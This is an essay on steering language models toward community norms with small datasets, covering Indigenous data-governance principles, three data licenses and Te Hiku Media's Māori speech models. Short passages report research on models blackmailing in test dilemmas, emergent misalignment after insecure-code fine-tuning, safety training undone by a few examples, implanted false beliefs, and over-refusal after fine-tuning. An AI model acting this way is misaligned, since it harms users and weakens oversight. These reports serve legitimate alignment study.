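The important question about norms is whether they are more like the format of an answer or more like mathematics. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested this with Llama 2 and Meta's chat version of it. They trained only the base model's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, to imitate the chat version. That change alone removed all the toxic and unsafe answers in their tests, but it recovered on average only 58 percent of the chat version's gain in mathematics and 78 percent of its gain in truthfulness.

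Avoiding toxic language therefore seems to be a shallow change, which fits the PALMS results. Following local norms probably takes both shallow changes and cultural knowledge. A respectful tone may take few examples, but to avoid suggesting a green hat as a gift in China, a model also needs information about what the hat implies there.

Chen and colleagues got less encouraging results with LIMA's data. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on the 1,000 examples raised its toxicity score from 0.77 to 0.86 and its harm score on dangerous requests from 3.84 to 4.63. The chat version's harm score was 1.00. The examples probably made the model more willing to help without teaching it when to refuse. This result, like that of the PALMS control set, suggests that good examples don't convey values they barely mention. A prompt with a few examples and no training cut the toxicity score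 to zero and the harm score to 1.29. Communities could try such a prompt before fine-tuning.

The quality of a small dataset is also hard to measure. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with the 1,000 longest entries in a machine-written dataset. Which set produced the better model depended on training settings that the researchers chose arbitrarily. A project that gets a poor result with one group of settings can't be sure that its examples caused it.

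Fine-tuning can also change a model's opinions unintentionally. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on two popular general-purpose datasets and asked them about subjects such as immigration. Training on real chatbot conversations made a small Llama model much more neutral on immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on machine-written tasks made it more supportive. Later preference tuning on standard data changed these stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair usually expressed similar values.

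The study by Bhatia and colleagues raises a doubt about applying PALMS today. Solaiman and Dennison started from GPT-3 models that had not yet gone through this kind of fine-tuning. A community that starts from a finished assistant may have to overcome stances that the developer's data has already set. However, Bhatia and colleagues used large datasets, so their study doesn't show how few examples are enough.

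### How many examples developers use now

Recent work on teaching values still emphasizes quality but uses far more than 80 examples. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used 5,000 machine-written examples for each of 66 values. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers chose quality over quantity when teaching the model safety and helpfulness, but they still needed a broad range of examples and reinforcement learning. These choices suggest that developers who can easily generate data see little reason to stop at 80 examples, though they don't prove that 80 would have failed.

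Better examples can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Three million tokens of thoughtful advice to people facing ethical problems worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, which cut misbehavior from 19 percent of cases to about 1 percent. Even the smaller dataset had four times as many tokens as LIMA's, and a model wrote it, so good examples don't always require human authors.

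Examples also leave open what a model should learn from them. The PALMS answer about beauty could teach a model that beauty is subjective, or that the safe reply to any personal question is "it depends". In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got two copies of a base model to learn different values from identical examples of preferences about cheese. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. After training on the examples, the first copy preferred affordable items in other areas, and the second favored pro-American positions.

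In a separate safety test, training on such documents before fine-tuning cut the number of fine-tuning examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60. The documents came to 41 million tokens, almost half as much as all the Tswana text that Yu and colleagues could gather for their African models. Li and colleagues had a model write the documents from a short statement of values. A community could do the same with its own statement, but a machine would then have written most of the training text.

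If a few examples can change a model's behavior, a few more can reverse the change. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety training. Small datasets can also repair a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the models' earlier behavior. A community that releases a model with its norms built in therefore can't count on the next user to keep those norms.

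## The view that communities must govern their own data

Advocates of data sovereignty want a people to control data in its language even if scraped data would produce a better model. If a company wrote 80 excellent examples of Māori etiquette without consulting any Māori, these advocates would still object.

Te Hiku Media (2022), in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, bases the case for community governance on history and ancestry. Outsiders have exploited Indigenous knowledge for centuries, often without consent, payment or credit. Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones, whom Gazibara quotes, said outsiders had beaten the language out of Māori grandparents and now "want to sell our language back to us as a service". The station regards data as a taonga, a treasure that links living people to their ancestors. It therefore calls itself the data's kaitiaki, or guardian, rather than its owner. A guardian decides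 who may use the data, but must decide on behalf of the people it came from.

The view has some support in law. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) gives these peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions, though the declaration doesn't bind states as a treaty would. Māori have a stronger legal claim. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over their taonga (treasures), and that New Zealand law recognizes the Māori language as a taonga.

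When a people claims control over its language, the claim in practice mostly concerns recordings, stories, genealogies and the tools that developers build from them. It does not stop anyone from learning to speak the language. Language models make it harder to separate the language from these materials, because a model learns the grammar from the recordings and stories.

### The CARE Principles

The best-known statement of the view is the CARE Principles, which cover Indigenous data of every kind. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) published them in 2019. According to its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, they were drafted at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. GIDA criticized the open-data movement for concentrating on making data easier to share and ignoring differences in power and history.

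The principles don't mention language models, so applying them to training takes some interpretation. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a model on stories that a tribal archive recorded from the tribe's elders.

Collective benefit means that the people should gain from the data as a group, so paying each storyteller would not be enough. The developer might also give the archive a free transcription tool or a share of the revenue. If the tribe's schools couldn't afford the finished model, the project would fail this principle however well the model scored.

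Authority to control means that the people decide how others collect, use and share the data. The developer would have to ask whoever governs the archive before training, and accept a refusal or a limit such as "speech recognition only". Using the same stories later for a chatbot would require a new request. Scraping violates this principle most plainly, because the developer takes the data without asking anyone.

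Responsibility means that people who work with the data must show how their work supports the community and must help it build its skills. The developer would need to record which models used which stories, report poor results as well as good ones, and perhaps train the archive's staff to run the model.

Ethics means putting the people's rights and welfare first at every stage, including in uses nobody has planned yet. Before training, the developer and the tribe would discuss possible harms, such as a synthetic voice that imitates a dead elder. A university ethics board could not decide alone what counts as harm.

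GIDA presents CARE as a complement to the FAIR principles, a 2016 standard for research data. FAIR data is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, which means people can locate it, learn how to get it, combine it with other data and understand it well enough to use it again. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, point out that FAIR data doesn't have to be open, as long as the conditions of access are clear. The tribal archive could therefore satisfy both sets of principles with a public catalog entry stating that the elders must approve each use.

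Brown and colleagues go further and argue that control over data depends on being able to find it. New Zealand's universities have no way to track the Māori research data they hold, so neither the universities nor Māori can govern it. The problem is worse in web-scale training data, where language identification programs often mislabel text in small languages, so the communities that speak those languages can hardly assert authority over text that nobody knows is theirs.

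Canada's OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) apply to First Nations and are about two decades older than CARE. A First Nation owns its information collectively, controls how others gather and use it, and can see it no matter who holds it. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three principles easier to enforce. CARE has no separate principle of possession and covers the duties of outsiders in more detail. Under a strict reading of OCAP, our developer would run the training on the First Nation's computers instead of taking a copy.

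### Three licenses

Principles are voluntary, but a license gives permission on stated conditions, and a user who ignores those conditions may be breaking the law. Three licenses apply community control to language data in different ways.

Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga license is named after the Māori word for guardianship. The station does not release Māori data openly, and it judges each request by tikanga, or Māori custom. Users must respect the people the data came from, and any benefit must go back to them. Developers must sign a binding agreement to use the station's speech tools through its API. According to Kukutai, they may not use the tools for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language data, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty.

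Te Hiku Media's terms for users' own data vary by product. Under its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send data through the interface remain the guardians of that data. Users of Kaituhi, a transcription tool, also remain guardians of their data. Te Hiku Media forbids anyone to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. Rongo, a pronunciation app, keeps recordings on the user's device. If the user chooses to share them, Te Hiku Media becomes the recordings' guardian and may use them to improve its own models.

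Te Hiku Media calls its license a "living license" and expects to change it. That lets the station respond to uses it didn't foresee, but makes planning harder for developers. Other organizations need the station's approval to adopt the license. A New Zealand government lab got that approval and, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, uses the license by default for Māori cultural content.

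Chijioke Okorie, Melissa Omino and other researchers wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) in 2024. "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising up a community. All users must credit the creators and share adapted versions on the same terms. Users in developing countries, meaning any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income, pay nothing. Users elsewhere must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider specifies. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) suggest that this benefit could be money, access to computing or an equal part in the work.

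Accounts differ on whether African companies that build products with the data may sell them in their own countries. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use it commercially only outside those countries. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, Omino's law center at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says the same. But Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*, reports that the legal text contains no general restriction on commercial use. If Okorie and Omino are right, a Nairobi startup that used the data to build an app for Dholuo, a major Kenyan language, could not sell it to Dholuo speakers in Kenya, even though Okorie and Omino want to help this kind of company.

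The first dataset under NOODL was a collection of Dholuo speech, whose contributors chose the license at workshops. As of April 2026, it was still the only one, so it is too early to know whether companies in rich countries will provide the benefits or use other data.

The third license, Esethu, comes from Lelapa AI, a South African company, and its partners. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) released ten hours of isiXhosa speech under it, recorded by eight paid speakers. Research and other non-commercial use is free anywhere, under a standard Creative Commons license. Companies must request a separate commercial license and pay a fee, which the dataset's makers waive for African companies. The commercial agreement requires the makers to spend all proceeds on new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages. Speakers benefit through paid recording work rather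 than a share of the profits.

Rajab and colleagues project that this reinvestment could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. Their stated assumptions don't seem to support that. Monthly revenue starts at 1 percent of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20 percent a quarter, which adds up to about 16 percent of that cost over the year. At the same cost per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours of speech, so a language community should not count on license fees to fund its next dataset.

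The table compares the main terms.

| | Kaitiakitanga | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | Te Hiku Media, by Māori custom | The dataset's provider, ideally with the language community | The dataset's makers |
| Research | By request | Free in developing countries; elsewhere in return for a benefit | Free |
| Commercial use by local companies | By request | No fee, but accounts of the limits differ | By request, no fee |
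| Commercial use by outside companies | By request | In return for a benefit | By request, for a fee |
| Adapted datasets | No building Māori datasets with the station's tools | Same or compatible license | Same license |
| Where the benefit goes | To the people the data came from | Wherever the provider decides | Into new African-language datasets |

The same person would face very different terms under the three licenses. A doctoral student in London could use the isiXhosa recordings for free, would owe the Dholuo provider some benefit, and would have to persuade Te Hiku Media that the project was consistent with Māori values. Permission under Te Hiku's license depends mainly on the purpose of the work, while the terms of the other two depend mostly on where the user is and whether the use is commercial.

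### Which companies count as African

Rajab and colleagues found it hard to decide which companies should be exempt from the Esethu fee. They settled on exempting companies that are registered and headquartered in an African country, as well as companies that operate outside Africa but whose largest shareholding is African.

Both tests can give odd results. An American corporation's subsidiary could pass the first by registering and basing its headquarters in Johannesburg, even if all its profits went to the United States. A startup founded and run by Kenyans in Nairobi could fail it if the company registered in Delaware, as many African startups do to attract American investors. The second test might not help the startup, since it is for companies operating abroad, and the founders may no longer hold the largest stake after selling shares to investors. It is also unclear whether "largest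 shareholding" means the biggest single shareholder or all African shareholders together. On the first reading, a company might pass with one African investor holding 20 percent if the rest of its shares were spread among many Europeans.

NOODL avoids these questions by sorting countries instead of companies. That makes the license easier to apply, but Tarkowski notes that Chinese AI companies owe nothing under it, because the World Bank doesn't class China as high-income. They would pay under Esethu, and so would a small company in Brazil or Bangladesh. Lelapa had argued for this narrower exemption when NOODL's creators asked for comments, because power also differs within the developing world.

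Such differences also exist within Africa. At *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems*, a 2025 panel at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the South African AI specialist Deshni Govender said that exploitation often happens inside African countries in the name of open collaboration. The Esethu waiver treats a large company in Cairo the same as a village cooperative in the Eastern Cape, where most isiXhosa speakers live. Basing the fee on a company's revenue instead of its nationality might serve the purpose better, though it would not protect African companies from smaller foreign competitors.

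### When a speaker agrees and the group does not

Consent to the use of language data usually comes from one person, who signs a form before being recorded. A community may think that some of what the person knows isn't one person's to give away.

Suppose a tribe tells certain stories only in winter, as some Native American peoples do, and only to its own members. An elder who fears that the stories will disappear records one for a language dataset. The elder understands the project, signs the form and accepts payment, and so has given full individual consent. The tribe's council objects, because other families also inherited the story and agreed to keep it within the tribe. A person who hears the story can learn when to repeat it and to whom, but a model trained on it may repeat parts of it to anyone at any time of year.

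The law would probably side with the elder. New Zealand's Privacy Act, for example, recognizes no collective right to privacy, according to Kukutai. Copyright may help neither the elder nor the council. Omino points out in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* that the copyright in a recording belongs to whoever made it, often a researcher or a company.

The case for collective consent is easiest to see with genealogies. Many Māori consider whakapapa, which includes ancestry and DNA, to be sacred. One person's family tree also reveals facts about cousins who never consented, so even someone who believes only in individual rights has a reason to ask the family. The case is harder to make for the winter story, because publishing it need not expose any particular person. Siding with the council means accepting that a group can have rights over a tradition that its members don't have as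 individuals.

Mejia Pardo, Murray and Addo (2026) criticize existing consent rules for focusing on individuals and not addressing later reuse of the data. They propose that projects also obtain a "social license" for reuse. On the IGF panel, Omino proposed consulting the community first and then letting individuals decide. Both could reconsider as uses change, and the community could veto harmful uses. Under this arrangement, the council could keep the winter story out of the dataset but could not make the elder record anything.

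A council with a veto might use it to suppress an embarrassing account of its own conduct. The tribe would also have a weaker claim if the elder had recorded a childhood memory instead. A project could require the group's consent only for inherited material and leave personal memories to the speaker. Someone would still have to decide which stories were inherited and which were personal, and many are partly both.

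### The case for open licenses

Supporters of open data worry that restrictions meant to protect languages will hurt them. Their first argument is that one person's use of data leaves just as much for everyone else. CODATA's *Data Sharing Principles in Developing Countries*, from a 2014 workshop in Nairobi, uses this reasoning and warns that restricting access to publicly funded data can be inefficient. The argument is weaker for recordings that a community made with its own money, but public bodies and foundations pay for many language datasets.

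Open data also makes research easier to check and extend. Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer speech recordings, has more than 30,000 hours in over 180 languages. It is released under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that puts material in the public domain, so anyone can use the recordings for any purpose without payment or credit. Irish volunteers used them to fine-tune speech models, and Raj and Conway used them to show how badly Whisper transcribes Irish. Other researchers can repeat that test without asking permission. Large developers can also add open data to their models, which many speakers will use whether or not a local alternative exists.

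Custom licenses can also hinder African researchers. A team that merged the Dholuo and isiXhosa recordings into one dataset would have to share it under a NOODL-compatible license for one provider and under Esethu's Creative Commons terms for the other. The team probably couldn't do both unless the providers made an exception. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that new licenses add to the confusion and call for tools to check which ones are compatible.

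Their main reply is that equal terms favor users who already have computers, engineers and money. They illustrate this with an invented story based on conversations with African researchers. Four friends build a dataset of 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global company soon turns the dataset into a translation tool that local schools can't afford. In *The NOODL license*, Omino says this kind of competition reduces African developers to "data collectors".

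Okorie and Omino also cite a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law could not treat people with visual disabilities as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. The ruling supports the idea that fairness can require different rules for different users. But the precedent is imperfect because the court removed a barrier for disadvantaged readers, whereas NOODL adds one for advantaged companies.

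The story about the four friends doesn't show by itself that open data made anyone worse off. The friends still have their dataset, and the schools had no translation tool before. The harm depends on whether the company's early arrival stops a cheaper local tool from succeeding. Tarkowski argues that it does, because large companies can combine open data with their other resources and take over a market before local developers are ready. That is plausible, but neither Tarkowski nor Okorie and Omino support it with market data. Contributors could also reasonably feel cheated even if they had lost nothing, since they gave their voices to help their community, not to enrich a company.

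The dispute has reached Common Voice. The IGF panel's moderator, Mark Irura, described a change of mood among language communities and asked the speakers to discuss the unintended effects of CC0. Lilian Wanzare, who led the work on the Dholuo dataset, replied that open sharing and benefit sharing can coexist. Omino said that the communities she had consulted mostly wanted something lasting that everyone could use, and that royalties didn't quite provide that. Mozilla had already supported the development of NOODL, and its newer Data Collective is meant to let those who share datasets keep control of them.

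Common Voice recordings are consented data, since each volunteer agrees to the CC0 terms. Critics object that these terms require nothing in return and that one volunteer can't consent for everyone who speaks the language. Supporters could answer that giving away a recording of an ordinary sentence, unlike a sacred story, harms nobody else. CC0 is easier to defend for such sentences than for genealogies or ceremonial speech.

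Te Hiku Media itself warns that secrecy can also do harm, because people who withhold knowledge for fear of exploitation may keep it from their own relatives and so fail to pass it on. About 84 percent of the members of the station's tribes live outside its region, so the station put its archive online for them while keeping control of the platform.

Much of the disagreement is about who chooses the license. According to Tarkowski, funders of African datasets typically require CC0, and Okorie found that many language researchers used open licenses without fully understanding them. Okorie and Omino want funders to let dataset creators choose, which would still allow a community to pick CC0. A cautious community has reason to start with a stricter license, because it can open its data later but can't impose new terms on copies people have already made under CC0.

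## The view that pretraining sets the limit

Skeptics argue that fine-tuning on little data mostly brings out what a model already learned in pretraining, as the superficial alignment hypothesis implies. Pretraining text contains very little about how small communities think people should behave, so a small community may control its dataset completely and still be unable to change a model much with it. On this view, a small dataset should work well for American manners, which the web describes at length, and badly for the manners of a people with a few thousand members, even though they have more reason to want such a dataset.

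Solaiman and Dennison's doubt about using PALMS for underrepresented cultures rests on the same reasoning. If GPT-3 was extrapolating from similar text in its pretraining data, a small dataset should be able to steer it toward nearly any position, because that data is so broad. But the model would have little to extrapolate from for a culture that the data barely covers. They tested neither idea, since they worked only in American English.

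### Cultural content at each stage of training

Much work on culture in language models assumes that the models already have the cultural knowledge and only need the right prompt. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) questioned this by examining the training data. The researchers had a language model label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets as cultural or not. "Cultural" covered etiquette, festivals, moral attitudes and stereotypes, but also an arithmetic problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees. The table shows the datasets that represented the main stages of training.

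| Stage | Dataset | Cultural items (%) | Cultural items within humanities and arts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0 | 88.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.1 | 49.0 |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 17.9 | 35.7 |
| Fine-tuning for reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8 | 26.0 |

Much of the decline in cultural content comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics made up 42 percent of the labeled prompts in Dolci and 89 percent of those in OpenThoughts, and few mathematics problems involve a custom. But the cultural share also fell within the humanities. Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from stage to stage, although UltraFeedback, which has little mathematics, had a larger cultural share overall than Dolci.

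The exact figures are uncertain. The labeling model read whole web pages from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later stages, and a long page has more chances to mention something cultural. Native speakers who labeled a sample by hand also disagreed a lot about what counted as culture. A drop from 65 percent to under 1 percent is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the smaller differences may not mean much.

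These results support only part of the skeptics' argument that pretraining is to blame, because the pretraining data was the most cultural of the four. If later training crowds out culture, a cultural dataset added at that stage might supply what is missing. Small communities are worse off, because the cultural text concentrates on relatively few places. Of the 50 places that came up most often in CulturaX's cultural text, only one was in Africa and one in South America. Including more languages brought in more places but soon stopped raising the share of text that was cultural.

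### What more cultural training did

Sahu and colleagues then tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. The first was to fine-tune the instruction-tuned model on 474,800 examples that the labeling model had marked as cultural. These came from a version of Dolci that the team had expanded by translating English prompts into 66 languages.

For the second, they started from the base model and used the whole expanded dataset of 3.1 million examples, cultural or not, with the labels attached. A request for help with an email to a boss in Korea, for instance, carried labels for Korea and for culture as social interaction. The model learned to write labels before its answer, and the researchers removed many labels from the prompts so that it wouldn't depend on users to supply them. They compared the result with a model trained the same way without labels.

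| Test | Tuned model | Tuned model after cultural fine-tuning | Base model trained without labels | Base model trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd: is this behavior acceptable in this country? | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BLEnD: everyday cultural facts | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ: avoiding stereotypes | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
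| Global MMLU: general knowledge | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

Cultural fine-tuning barely changed the three cultural scores and lowered the mathematics score by five points. The labels added eight points on NormAd and six on BBQ without lowering the mathematics score. They didn't help with everyday cultural facts, which makes sense because a label can help a model find what it has learned but can't supply facts it never learned, such as what people in Ethiopia eat for breakfast.

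Even the NormAd gain depends on how the model answers. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the one trained with labels scored lower (64.7) than the one trained without them (68.6). Cultural fine-tuning looked better when the questions were in English and the model answered directly, raising the score from 74.3 to 77.7. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences could be noise.

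Sahu and colleagues call the fine-tuning results disappointing and note that earlier studies did better with data that people had curated for its cultural content. Filtering a general dataset finds only the culture already in it, while a community can write down what is missing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about small community datasets. It also doesn't test the claim in the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*, because the researchers never varied the pretraining data.

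### Whether fine-tuning can add facts

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts as well as bring out existing knowledge, but the model often gets worse at other facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 factual questions that it could already answer and 8,000 that it could not. The model learned about 95 percent of the new answers, but its accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93 percent to 78 percent. When the researchers trained only on familiar facts, that accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

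The damage came mainly from names that resemble each other. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the invented names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. A community's history is full of personal and place names, so a dataset about it could well cause this kind of interference. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss to about two points by penalizing the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

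The model may also still hold some of the knowledge it seems to have lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports experiments in which recall of old facts collapsed during training on new ones and then partly returned, although the model never saw the old facts again.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned a base model on 3,468 answers written by volunteers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The person's Wikipedia page supported only 36 percent of the model's claims. They then removed from the training answers every claim that the base model couldn't reliably recall, about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. The share of supported claims rose to 56 percent, but the new model refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and made only half as many supported claims in total.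 This remedy wouldn't help a community that wants to teach a model its history, because it would delete the facts that the model doesn't know.

The best evidence that fine-tuning can add real knowledge comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a large Llama model to believe false statements, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Besides repeating the statements, models trained this way used them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended them when another model argued against them. Statements that contradicted basic science were more fragile. Customs absent from a model's training data should be easier to teach than such statements, because they don't contradict anything it has learned.

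But Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each statement. A model wrote them all from a description a few paragraphs long, and the training worked in large part because they were varied. Small collections of text lack this variety. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that specialized documents seldom repeat a fact, which makes the fact hard to teach through continued pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also found plain continued pretraining on a small collection ineffective, and recommends having a model expand the collection first. *KItCAT* proposes a method that takes less compute, replacing random words in the input so that the model sees many versions of each passage.

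A community that uses a model to expand its few pages about a custom would need to check a good sample of the results, because a model that doesn't know the custom may fill gaps with details from elsewhere. For plain facts, looking up relevant text and adding it to the prompt may be better than training at all. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites earlier research in which this worked better than fine-tuning.

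### Whether the knowledge is really missing

The amount of training data in a language is one of the strongest predictors of performance, according to the survey *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026). In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopia.

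A wrong answer doesn't always mean missing knowledge, though. The tuned Tiny Aya model got 12 percent of BLEnD's Ethiopian questions right in the local-language set and 31 percent in the English set, while its score on questions about the United States was 63 or 64 percent in both. Much of the Ethiopian failure apparently came from the model's difficulty with the local language.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested this more carefully with about 80 models and 13 places. The models answered questions about local culture and questions with no cultural content, each in English and in the local language. The neutral questions showed how much worse a model did simply because it was working in the local language. After adjusting for that difference, models had better access to local knowledge in the local language than in English in nearly every setting. For the languages in that study, teaching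 a model the language better might bring out cultural knowledge it already has.

A study by He and colleagues found something similar with taboos. After fine-tuning, the share of taboos that a mid-sized Qwen model both recognized and respected rose from 29 to 75 percent in English and from 31 to 59 percent in Spanish. They suggest that the Spanish gain was smaller because Qwen's pretraining included weaker Spanish data, which is what skeptics would predict. But a Llama model in the same test gained as much in Spanish as in Chinese. Training only on hidden-taboo questions also made Qwen overcautious, and its accuracy on direct questions fell from 76 to 69 percent until the researchers added questions based on the World Values Survey.

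Nearly all of this evidence concerns national cultures, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out many smaller language communities. Nobody has shown directly that models lack knowledge about the culture of a people with a few thousand members, but it is a reasonable guess given how little text exists in the languages of such communities.

### A rule about who speaks first

Someone can state a norm in a sentence even if it was absent from a model's training data. Suppose that in one community the oldest member of the host family speaks first at any gathering. A visitor asks a model for advice before a meeting about a new well. If the model has the rule, it can tell the visitor to let the oldest host speak first.

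Current models are good at this kind of task when the rule is in the prompt. When Arif and colleagues stated the true norm as well as the country, the three models' advice fit the norm in 93 to 96 percent of cases, compared with 58 to 75 percent when they gave only the country. The models also readily followed false norms, which is bad for reliability but suggests that they can apply a rule they haven't learned for that country. However, many of the false norms probably matched the models' default assumptions, so they may have been easy to follow.

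The test was also easy because the researchers built each scenario around the norm it tested. Real gatherings are more complicated. If the oldest host is ill and her younger brother is the village head, the rule doesn't specify whether he speaks next or everyone waits for the next oldest. If the grieving family stays silent at funerals and a guest speaks first, a model that has only the rule will confidently give the visitor bad advice. It may also have no way to determine whether "oldest" refers to age or the seniority of a family line, or whether a greeting counts as speaking.

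The community could write these exceptions down, but the number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no circumstance, such as whether it is a funeral or whether the oldest host is present. Four circumstances make 16 combinations, which someone could cover in an afternoon, while ten make 1,024. Members may also leave out what seems too obvious to mention, whereas a large body of their stories and conversations would contain much of it in passing.

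Pretraining helps the model somewhat here. The training data describes many other societies in which elders speak first and funerals suspend the usual rules, so the model might guess that an exception exists and tell the visitor to ask. A partial explanation can also do harm. In one *CultureScope* test, models given a little cultural information in the prompt did worse than models given none, and improved only once they had enough. A project that can produce only a short dataset might do better to explain one custom thoroughly than to list fifty.

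### What would count against the view

Skeptics predict that a model will need many more examples to learn the norms of a thinly documented community than those of a well-documented one. To test this, members of both communities could write examples to the same standard, and researchers could count how many a model needs before other members of each community approve of, say, 80 percent of its advice in new situations. If the counts were about the same, pretraining would not be setting the limit for norms, though it might still do so for facts.

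The researchers would first have to try many prompts to find out which abilities the model already has. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training. Training may need only a few examples to bring out a hidden ability, but it needs more to teach a missing one.

*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) found that training a model on cultural images and text helped most in underrepresented languages, which points against the skeptics' view. But those languages may simply have had more room to improve, and the study didn't measure how many examples each one needed.

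Small datasets can shift how a model represents people's opinions. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with World Values Survey responses from 63 groups in three countries, sorted by sex, age and education. They fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on fewer than 1,200 examples about the five groups it matched worst. The mismatch fell by 16.8 percent, and all five groups improved. These groups were all American, though, and the web already has plenty of text by Americans. After the fine-tuning, the five worst-matched groups were all older Chinese people, so communities that share a model would need to check whether improving the match for one group had worsened it for another.

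## How speech and language tools built on community data perform

The skeptics' argument is mostly about facts and norms, which are hard to test. Speech recognition is easier to test, because anyone who knows the language can compare a transcript with the recording and count the mistakes. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand's far north, provides the fullest example of what a community can do with its own recordings.

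### Te Hiku Media's models

In 2018 the station asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud and send in the recordings. According to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totaling 310 hours. The station told contributors that they would still own their audio and that it would act as the recordings' guardian. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, said that only a Māori organization could have done it. This fits the idea that consent can affect a model by changing what people contribute, but nobody ran the same campaign on worse terms to compare.

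Te Hiku trained its first model on these recordings using DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source software. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 400 hours of training data, so people probably kept contributing after the tenth day.

The station then wanted a model that could also handle New Zealand English, because Māori speakers often switch between the two languages. Fine-tuning OpenAI's Whisper would have been the obvious shortcut. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. That was more than three times as much Māori audio as Te Hiku's first model had. In a blog post quoted in the teaching unit *Cultural Case Study*, the station wrote that its staff were excited about this option, then alarmed about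 where the Māori audio came from. OpenAI hadn't said, and the staff inferred that it had scraped the recordings.

Te Hiku instead trained a bilingual model from scratch on its own data. The model has 120 million weights, compared with 1,550 million for the large versions of Whisper, though Whisper also covers dozens of other languages.

The station's word error rate on its own benchmark fell from 27 percent for the first model to 10 percent. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports similar figures, with 92 percent accuracy for Māori and 82 percent for bilingual speech. NVIDIA supplied the software and chips, so it isn't a neutral source.

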